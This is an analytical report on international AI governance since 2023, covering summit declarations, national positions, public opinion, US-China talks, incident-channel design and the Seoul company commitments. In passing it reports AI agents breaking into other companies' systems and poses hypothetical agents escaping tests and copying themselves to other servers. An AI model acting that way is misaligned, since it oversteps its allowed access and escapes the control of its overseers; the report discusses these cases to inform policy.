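Critics of the focus on catastrophic risk often say that it distracts people from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risk, AI's immediate effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which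 concerned them much more throughout. This is good evidence about individuals but weaker evidence about governments, because ministers who spend time on bioweapons have less time for issues such as hiring software.

A third worry for many governments is being left behind. António Guterres has warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots", according to the United Nations. Kratsios used the same concern to argue against safety rules, which he said would protect established companies and isolate developing countries. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), written by a largely Chinese team, lists differences in development and in priorities among the obstacles to international cooperation.

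Governments that agree on every fact about a risk can still disagree about how much to give up to reduce it. Suppose that delaying a new model by a year would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, and that the model could help nurses diagnose patients where there is no doctor. A country with plenty of doctors would lose little by waiting, but one with few would lose a lot and could reasonably prefer not to wait, even though the catastrophe would kill its citizens too.

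### What governments signed at four summits

The texts that governments agreed on show the shift in priorities. The table compares the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministerial statement, the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit statement and the New Delhi declaration.

| Summit | Risks named | How strongly | Who endorsed it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No participant refused |
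| Seoul, May 2024 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | "Severe" without safeguards | 27 countries and the EU | China, Brazil and Ireland, which had all joined at Bletchley |
| Paris, February 2025 | Harm to the integrity of information; digital divides; market concentration | Mild; a promise to "keep addressing" the first | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China and India | The US and the UK |
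| New Delhi, February 2026 | None; a mention of "potential security aspects" | Very weak | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, the UK, China and Russia | Nigeria and Türkiye, among the Bletchley countries |

Of the four summit texts, Seoul's is the most specific about frontier risk and the only one without China. Since then, the texts have listed more countries and fewer risks. The New Delhi declaration does not use the word "risk", even in its section on secure and trusted AI.

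Summit declarations are better evidence of what the host wanted to discuss and what the most reluctant large country would sign than of what each government believes. In 2023, the United States and the United Kingdom signed a declaration that warned of "catastrophic" harm. In 2026 they signed one that mentioned no risks, although both had run tests for dangerous capabilities in the meantime and the scientific evidence of danger had grown.

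### Why the US and the UK refused in Paris

The two governments seem to have refused for nearly opposite reasons, as the Law Gazette pointed out, although their refusals at the same summit looked like a joint rejection of AI safety.

The United States gave no formal reasons for declining to sign the summit statement, which China signed. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He objected to an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". He also warned countries against cheap technology from authoritarian states, which he said meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" (DW).

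In the 2025 Paris summit statement, governments promised to make AI "sustainable for people and the planet" and to avoid market concentration, mentioned gender equality, and reaffirmed their support for the UN's planned Dialogue and scientific panel. A year later, White House official Michael Kratsios described climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" and criticised the UN Dialogue for an atmosphere of fear. The US probably objected more to these parts of the statement than to its few lines on safety, which required almost nothing of anyone.

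The UK did not sign the Paris summit statement. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the government agreed with much of it but felt that it did not give "enough practical clarity on global governance" or properly address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street also said that the statement did not reflect the UK's position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). The UK did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

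Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was not convinced by the UK's reasons for refusing to sign the Paris declaration in 2025. He said it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The UK's description of the text was fair, since governments made no promises in it about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. But the declaration the UK endorsed in New Delhi in 2026 is even vaguer about governance and has only two short paragraphs on security, so the same objection applied more strongly. Relations with Washington may partly explain why the UK endorsed only the second declaration, because the United States also refused in Paris and signed in New Delhi.

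By contrast, all EU delegations had voted to endorse the Paris text by 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

### How growth and access took over the agenda

The change of government in Washington mattered a great deal, but the summit agenda had begun to shift before it. Innovation and inclusivity were already priorities alongside safety at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and France had chosen its own broader themes. Hosts set the programme, and neither France nor India wanted another summit about danger. President Macron told the Paris summit that he too favoured cutting red tape, although he thought some regulation was necessary for people to trust AI.

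Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, wrote in *Expert Comment* that the Paris declaration was a welcome move away from the "AI safety" framing, but also called the summit a missed opportunity for global governance. Not everyone who wants stricter rules on AI wants the rules discussed at Bletchley.

Summit attendance also grew, from about 150 people at Bletchley to 300,000 in New Delhi, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), which describes the Indian event as more of a trade show than a policy conference. Brookings attributes the new focus to much of the world wanting to take part in AI and fearing that costs, regulations or unsuitable systems will keep it out.

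American companies have an interest in the same message. Kratsios said that the four largest planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and that over three quarters of the billion people who use leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. He announced programmes to help developing countries pay for American AI and to send volunteers to help them use it. Governments that want to sell AI can easily agree on a text about access with governments that want to buy it.

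The text signed in New Delhi requires very little of governments. They took note of a charter on spreading AI resources, a collection of successful uses of AI and a network of scientific institutions. On security, they recognised a shared library of tools, benchmarks and best practices. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. Brookings suggests the American signature might show some openness to voluntary cooperation. It may only mean that the text contained nothing for the United States to object to.

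Experts still discussed safety at the event. Yoshua Bengio presented the scientific report, and several side sessions covered how to test models too capable for existing benchmarks to measure. But governments no longer included the experts' conclusions in the declaration.

### Where five governments stood in late 2026

The United States accepts that frontier AI can be dangerous, but wants to deal with the danger at home. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said in New Delhi. That June, President Trump signed an order on voluntary review of frontier models. According to Fortune (2026), he had cancelled an earlier signing because he disliked the text and did not want to do anything that might hinder the American lead over China. Ten days after he signed the order, his government had two Anthropic models suspended on national security grounds, which suggests that it does not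 consider all such risks speculative.

In September, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star (2026), *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

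The European Union's AI Act covers both sides of the Bletchley argument. It bans some uses outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. In a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, the EU asks these developers to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The EU therefore wants companies to assess loss of control now, while experts still disagree about how likely it is. The EU endorsed all four summit texts.

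Ritchie and colleagues describe the United Kingdom's approach as less cautious than the EU's but more willing to address risks than the American one. The UK emphasises national security and relies on its testing institute. In her letter of July 2025, Twycross said that the government was "clear in our ambition" to bring forward AI legislation, and that any law would have to fit a broader international approach to AI security.

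China presents its position as a balance between development and safety. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh list official Chinese documents since 2023 that include measures against loss of control, contrary to the common claim that only Western governments take this risk seriously. China already has rules on labelling AI-generated content and on generative AI services, and it has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose work is not a government document, call for a UN-centred system and criticise export controls and "technological blockades". For China, which cannot freely buy the best chips, being cut off from technology is also a risk.

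India's priorities are access and practical use. It aims to build AI into public digital services in its 22 official languages, without trying to produce every chip and model itself. In its November 2025 governance guidelines, the government preferred responsible innovation to cautionary restraint, other things being equal, and saw no immediate need for a separate AI law. But India endorsed all four summit texts, including the Seoul statement on weapons and loss of oversight. It seems to regard these dangers as real but less urgent than getting AI to people who lack it.

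The five governments are closer on misuse than their speeches suggest, since all of them have endorsed texts that mention it. They disagree most about who should decide. The United States wants each country to govern AI for itself, the EU relies on its own law but also supports international texts, and China wants the UN at the centre.

### Do populations differ as much as governments?

Public opinion on AI differs a lot between countries, but it does not closely match official positions. Pew Research Center (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, surveyed more than 28,000 people in 25 countries. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. The US government is the most optimistic of the five governments, but Americans were among the most worried, at 50%, along with Italians.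 South Korea, which co-hosted the second safety summit, was the least worried, at 16%.

Pew did not include China, but the *Ipsos AI Monitor 2024* did. In it, 83% of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, and its samples in China and India are more urban and better educated than the general population, so the real gap may be smaller, though it is unlikely to be zero.

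There is more agreement on regulation. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 70% thought AI needed regulation. People were more willing to trust AI in emerging economies (57%) than in advanced ones (39%), which fits poorer countries' greater interest in access.

People disagree about whom to trust to regulate AI. In Pew's survey, 89% of Indians but only 44% of Americans trusted their own country to do so effectively. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. An American-led or Chinese-led system would struggle to win over foreign voters.

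None of these survey questions was about frontier AI, though. Someone who likes a translation app may still fear an AI-designed virus, and the surveys don't measure how many people hold both views.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5%. When the question specified that the cause was people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%, even though the second outcome is one way of reaching the first and so cannot be more likely. These figures show that many researchers are worried, but they are not careful estimates that a government could use to set policy.

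The same researchers worried about both present and future harms. 86% of them had "substantial" or "extreme" concern about false information, such as deepfakes, a higher share than for any other scenario on the list.

Where researchers come from may also affect their view of the facts. In a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, those from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task within about 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take 74. Both forecasts are badly out of date, but the gap shows that specialists who read the same papers can have very different expectations.

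### What more evidence could settle

Evidence could settle some of the factual disputes. A large trial could show whether a model gives novices more help than the internet with laboratory tasks like those needed for a weapon. Incidents in real use can show whether AI agents behave as badly there as they do in experiments. Kratsios's argument that safety rules entrench large companies is also partly factual, and economists could check it by counting the new firms that enter a market before and after a rule takes effect.

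The events of 2026 suggest that evidence changes governments' domestic policies sooner than their positions on international rules. After AI agents broke into other companies' systems that summer, the United States obtained safety commitments from its own companies but opposed international control as strongly as before. More incidents might eventually change that too, but evidence about models cannot show whether the United States, the European Union or the United Nations ought to make the rules.

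Evidence can narrow a dispute over priorities without ending it. If a safety test delays a model by three weeks and costs little, a country that fears being left behind has less reason to object. If the test takes a year, safety does conflict with speed, and a government's choice between them depends on how much weight it gives to people who need help now.

Governments can still cooperate without agreeing on their reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement. *Bridging the gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposed it as a way for people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones to work together on AI policy. Participants in both roundtables at Bletchley already wanted better tests. An incident reporting system would also serve both groups, because a regulator can use the same procedure for a discriminatory program and an escaped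 agent. Testing also helps countries that mainly want to buy AI, because the results show what they are buying.

This approach works less well for open models. A model that anyone can download and adapt is often the cheapest way for a poor country to get capable AI, and governments at the Paris summit made open models central to their proposed solutions. But nobody can recall an open model if it turns out to be dangerous. When a model can both manage a rural clinic's records and help someone make a pathogen, releasing it helps some countries and alarms others, and careful wording won't satisfy both groups.

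A risk threshold could reduce the conflict by letting developers release models below it but not those above it. Most open models would probably stay available, and countries would argue about a few of the most capable. But the countries that depend on open models would want a say in setting the threshold, and the United States rejects any international body with the power to give them one.

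## Can the United States and China work on AI risk while they compete?

Frontier AI depends more on the United States and China than on any other countries. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has roughly 15%, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel cited by Brookings. A precaution that both countries agreed on would cover about 90% of that capacity.

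Both countries' models are also widely used abroad. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. Chinese models went from a small minority of its traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. OpenRouter's customers are probably not typical, but a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model would now affect other countries too.

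Rishi Sunak gave a similar reason for inviting China to Bletchley in 2023. He said a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Members of his party objected. Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, asked him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool for national security. Some MPs were also angry about allegations of Chinese spying in Parliament.

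The two camps were partly arguing about different things. Signing a joint declaration reveals no secrets, whatever the other signatories intend, but sharing access to models and test results might. The British organisers in effect compromised, since China signed the Declaration but took no part in the testing plan.

### Official contacts from 2023 to 2026

Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to start government talks on AI, according to Fudan University. The first round took place in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and a department of the foreign ministry led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*.

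The United States and China had different aims for the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the Americans as wanting a specialised channel for managing risk. The Chinese seemed to treat the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as they had treated earlier talks on climate.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement, quoted by Lonergan (2026) in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, is narrow. Either military could still use AI to detect a missile launch or advise a commander, and someone with three minutes to approve a machine's recommendation may control the decision only in name. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical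 Rivals Cooperate?*, write that the leaders also agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which goes further than the quoted statement.

The Geneva channel did not survive the change of government in Washington in January 2025. The Asia Society mainly blames the way the Americans had staffed it. Contact resumed in 2026, when President Donald Trump and Xi met three times:

- May, Beijing. The leaders agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
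- September, Washington. They agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.
- November, Shenzhen. They discussed AI again, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies.

The first of the new talks took place in New York a few days before the Washington meeting, during trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led those negotiations, so AI had moved from diplomats and security officials to the people who negotiate tariffs. Bessent and He talk often and have their leaders' attention, which the Geneva delegations may have lacked. But a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could now interrupt the work on AI too.

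### What the two governments announced in September

The White House described the agreement in a fact sheet on 25 September 2026, and the Chinese government published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
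| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, the two sides also agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese government did not use the term in its own version. The term may only be a courtesy to a president who likes it. But if an official understood it as researchers do, to mean AI far more capable than people, hardly any incident with today's models would qualify for the channel.

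The Chinese account of the leaders' conversation also included the points that the countries should jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that "AI must be kept under human control". Governments singled out these two risks, misuse and loss of control, at Bletchley. The White House passage on the dialogue omits both points and refers only to "risks and benefits".

The two militaries are also to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an AI system ever set off a military alarm, this military channel might matter more than the line for AI incidents.

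### Shenzhen and the November round

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He said the talks were also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

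It is unclear whether the promised November round of talks took place. The talks were still due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and neither government seems to have announced by early December that they had happened. Either government might count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen on 19 November as the exchange, though the two presidents are unlikely to have compared methods for testing models.

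After that meeting, Trump told NBC that "at least minimum guardrails" for AI would be good, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that the leaders had not gone into what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

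Trump's two statements are compatible if "guardrails" means something like the incident channel, which restricts nobody, but they are hard to reconcile if it means limits on what companies may build. Without a definition, each leader can interpret the term in his own way.

The next day, Bessent also reported an agreement on military AI in a television interview, which is so far the only source for it. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said the agreement was that people should take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that it covered only "major" operations. The difference is large, because an army makes thousands of small decisions a day that software could speed up. If China confirms either version, the agreement would extend the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons.

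Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

### Why cooperation is difficult

Export controls are the most visible obstacle. The United States designed them to protect its lead in AI, so Chinese officials have reason to suspect that an American proposal to limit frontier models has the same purpose. The controls also make practical cooperation harder. A shared computer for safety research, for example, would give Chinese scientists access to the kind of hardware that the United States tries to keep from them.

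American officials see their country's lead in AI as a safety measure. AsiaOne quotes Bessent calling it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. A larger lead gives the United States more time to be careful, but it also gives China a reason to hurry. China is already trying to build its own chips, and Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy under licence.

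Each side also suspects that the other's safety concerns are a trick. In September, Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win. Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States win, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. These accusations can't both be true, but a government that believes its rival's concerns are a trick has no reason to trust the rival's evidence, however good it is.

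Secrecy is a problem even between friendly governments, and it is much worse between the United States and China. To estimate how badly AI-assisted hackers could damage a country's networks, researchers may need to know how those networks work and where they are weak. Lonergan adds that China sees AI security partly as a matter of protecting the regime and the party. The Chinese government might treat a chatbot that spread banned political material as a serious incident, while the US government might not count it as an incident at all.

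The overlap between safety and capabilities research matters more when the collaborators are rivals. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, improves both safety and capabilities. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish the worry that joint research could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere from the worry that it could help the rival more than one's own side. A country with a large lead should worry more about the second, because it has more to give away.

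Past cooperation on ordinary AI research shows that the two countries can work together on AI risk while they compete. In 1998 Microsoft set up a research institute in China, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI research around the world. The institute also helped build up China's industry, so someone who wants to preserve the American lead could cite it as a warning, but American companies gained from the discovery too.

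### What joint research would reveal

Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of technical safety work where governments already cooperate or experts have proposed that they should. For each, they asked whether joint work would advance capabilities in general, help a rival in particular, expose secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm.

| Area | What each side might reveal | Other main danger |
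|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Chip designs, or the security of data centres that inspectors visit | A hidden flaw that lets one side fake compliance |
| Protocols and best practices | Little, if they record what both sides already know | One side shapes the rules to suit its own companies |
| Shared infrastructure | Details of national computing systems, but little from general testing software | A partner uses the computers to build stronger models, or sabotages them |
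| Evaluations | Ways to draw out a model's full abilities; secrets about weapons or cyber defence | A test that guides someone towards a dangerous capability |

They judged verification and protocols to be the less challenging areas, though they did not advise against the other two.

Verification ranks well because it can be limited to claims a party has already made, even though checking up on a rival sounds more intrusive than testing a model together. If a company says how much computing power it used to train a model, a good method would confirm or refute that figure and reveal nothing else. In an evaluation, testers try to learn something new about a model, and they may use instructions that bring out skills it does not normally show. One such instruction, asking a model to "think step by step", began as a simple way to get better answers, and some developers later built it into their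 products.

The Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance planes over each other's territory, worked on the same principle of limited disclosure. The planes could carry only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. The country being observed could inspect a plane before take-off or insist on supplying its own. Both sides knew beforehand roughly how much the other would see.

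But developing verification methods is much less sensitive than using them. Two teams can develop a method on old chips in a university laboratory, whereas an inspector in a working data centre sees its locks, cables and guards. The partners would also need to make sure neither had hidden a way to cheat in the method. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws.

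They acknowledge that their ranking compares the risks of cooperation but not the benefits. Protocols are safe partly because they contain what everyone already knows, so the least risky project may also be the least useful. Joint tests of whether AI models can help people make biological weapons would expose much more information, but both governments might also learn more from them about a danger they share.

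Bessent's plan to exchange best practices for testing could fall under two of the four areas, depending on what the two sides share. Discussing how many times to repeat a test and how to check an AI grader would be sharing protocols, which should worry nobody, but exchanging the questions in a bioweapons test would be sharing an evaluation of the most sensitive kind. The Network's published guidance on automated tests is already close to the safe version of this plan, and a Chinese institute could adopt or criticise it now, without a summit.

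### Scientists who meet unofficially

American and Chinese researchers have stayed in contact when their governments have not. Scientists from the two countries write more papers together than scientists from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author.

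The best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023 and bring together Western and Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Diplomats call such talks "track two", meaning that the participants do not represent their governments. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they recommended research on verification.

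Bucknall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about verification, but this is not fully independent support, because Bengio is a co-author and two other co-authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues.

Track-two participants can explore ideas that no official could safely raise, and governments can later take up those ideas or ignore them. However, participants cannot make promises for their governments. Chinese scholars may also find it hard to depart from official positions in public, and Western universities often ask staff to check foreign partners for links to their country's military. Still, when the official channel lapsed in 2025, people on both sides kept discussing the same problems. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* continued this kind of work in 2026 by pairing an American and a Chinese author.

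### What an incident channel needs

The two governments have said little about how their channel will work. According to Berkowitz, it is not clear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Three hypothetical incidents show what officials would have to settle. An American company's agent escapes from a test and disrupts a Chinese hospital's computers. Criminals download a Chinese open model and use it to attack American banks. A model in a Shanghai laboratory copies itself to a second server, and engineers shut it down before it does any harm.

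The governments would first need to define which of these events count. Under the OECD's terms, the hospital and the banks suffered incidents, while the Shanghai escape was only a hazard. China could adopt the same terms without joining the OECD. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals are well placed to work on a common definition because agreeing on one exposes no secrets. The definition would also have to specify how serious an incident must be and which details to share.

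Yang reports that for now the channel is only an open line between Bessent and He, with no standing technical staff. A minister can calm an angry counterpart, but working out what an agent is doing from its logs takes technical expertise. Each side would therefore need technical officers on duty at all hours who could reach the ministers quickly. They should be career staff, so that the channel does not lapse with the next election as the Geneva channel did.

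It makes some sense for the US Treasury to work with China on AI risk, because Trump's June 2026 order on reviewing frontier models also required it to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, as Brookings notes. But the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, is one of the lead agencies for those reviews. A Chinese official who sent the Treasury a technical report would have to assume that American intelligence analysts would read it, and American officials would make the same assumption about anything they sent to Beijing.

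The governments would also need a rule for when an alert is due. If the rule requires alerts for "serious" incidents without defining the term, the official with the most to lose from an honest answer will decide which incidents count. A better rule would depend on facts that are easy to check. For example, a government might have 24 hours to send an alert after learning that an AI agent from its territory has entered a system in the other country without permission, even if the agent did no damage.

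Even an alert works only if the government knows about the incident. No alert could help with the bank attack until somebody traced it to the Chinese model, because the developer of an open model does not see who runs it. Companies may also be slow to tell their governments. Even Australia, a close American ally, did not hear of the OpenAI agent's intrusion for months, so a prompt warning to China would first require faster reporting inside the United States.

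The hardest requirement to meet is giving governments a reason to report incidents. Suppose a government loses 20 points by sending an alert, through embarrassment and what the alert reveals about a model. If it stays silent and the other side traces the incident, the other side may mistake the incident for an attack and retaliate, a loss of 100 points. Silence is then the better choice only if the chance of discovery is below 20%.

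With these made-up numbers, the United States would do better to report the disrupted hospital, since Chinese investigators would probably trace the agent. China would do better to stay silent about the escape in Shanghai, which nobody abroad would notice. Yet other developers may have the most to learn from the Shanghai escape. The channel is therefore better suited to preventing misunderstandings than to collecting evidence about loss of control. The governments could make reporting slightly more likely by promising not to use an alert as grounds for sanctions, and by answering each report with one of comparable value.

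Without verification, a government that had deliberately used an AI agent to break into a rival's network could also use the channel to claim that the agent had escaped. The victim would want logs to check the claim, but logs would reveal a lot about the model. This problem has no neat solution, though lying would carry some risk for a government that expected to need the channel again.

### The Cold War comparison

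People often compare the AI channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. The comparison fits the danger Bessent described, because in both cases one government might mistake an accident for an attack and respond before anyone could explain.

Yang argues that a nuclear-style hotline fits only part of the problem. A handful of states own nuclear weapons, keep them in known places and control them through a chain of command, while AI models are spread among companies, criminals and ordinary users in every country. A president calling about a missile knows whether he ordered the launch, but he may know less about an AI agent than the company that built it, and the company may not know much either. Yang would prefer an early-warning system like those for infectious disease, which are designed for outbreaks that can start anywhere.

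A closer precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The United States and China have not yet agreed to report any specific kind of AI incident to each other.

A hotline also works only if both governments answer it. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the US defence secretary. Hotlines are least reliable during political crises, when people most want them, which is another argument for routine contact between technical staff.

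Cold War rivals also shared safety technology. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this was possible because both sides gained from fewer accidents, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. Some AI safety tools may meet both conditions, such as a method for shutting down an escaped agent that works on any model. A training technique that makes a model more obedient probably would not.

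### Do talks help, or do they buy a rival time?

Lonergan thinks the talks could be useful, but only in a limited way. She classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and might prevent an accidental escalation. They don't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power. According to ABC News, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

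Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both have declared how much AI matters to them as competitors (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

Those who fear losing the race estimate the stakes differently. In June, Bessent himself called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). If that is right, any delay is dangerous. For example, if China were six months behind and the United States alone paused for six months to negotiate, the American lead would be gone before the two countries had agreed on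 anything.

This is a strong objection to a pause by one side, and Amodei partly shares the worry. When he announced that Anthropic would slow down in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. But he argued that regulating frontier AI properly would require the two countries to cooperate. A pause would preserve the gap between them if each could check that the other was complying, but it might not if it rested on trust.

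The concern that talks give China time to catch up is a weak objection to what the two governments have agreed so far. Six months of talks do not reduce the American lead if American companies keep working in the meantime, and nobody has asked them to stop. Talks could still help China catch up indirectly if Washington held back on chip controls for fear of upsetting Beijing. That did not happen in November, when the United States tightened the controls and the leaders met anyway.

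A more realistic danger is that the talks replace work on the risk. Leaders can point to a dialogue with no agenda and a channel that nobody staffs, and the public may believe that somebody is dealing with the problem. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December 2026. By then their officials could at least name a duty officer on each side and send a test message, without either country giving up any of its lead.

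## Have the promises made since 2023 been kept, and could they be made binding?

The United States and China have promised each other little that an outsider could check. Companies and ministers made much more specific promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024, due about nine months later. Most of the companies did at least part of what they had promised, but the governments missed their deadline. The European Union and California have since made some of the companies' promises compulsory.

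### What companies and ministers promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit in February 2025. This document explains how a company looks for severe risks and what it does about them.

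AGORA's archive of AI policy documents contains the full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Companies agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless they reduced it, explain how they chose them, and say what they would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold, a stronger commitment than any that governments had obtained at Bletchley.

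But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". A company can also change its approach later, as long as it publishes its reasons. If its new model is about to cross a threshold, it can therefore keep its promise by raising the threshold.

Thresholds set jointly by governments could have closed this gap, because no company could have raised them. The day after the companies' announcement, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said at the AI Seoul Summit that they planned to identify common thresholds with companies and researchers, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. The ministers aimed to develop proposals but did not commit to setting thresholds.

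### How many companies published a framework

Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed 12 companies with published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, although xAI's was still a draft. Six companies had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

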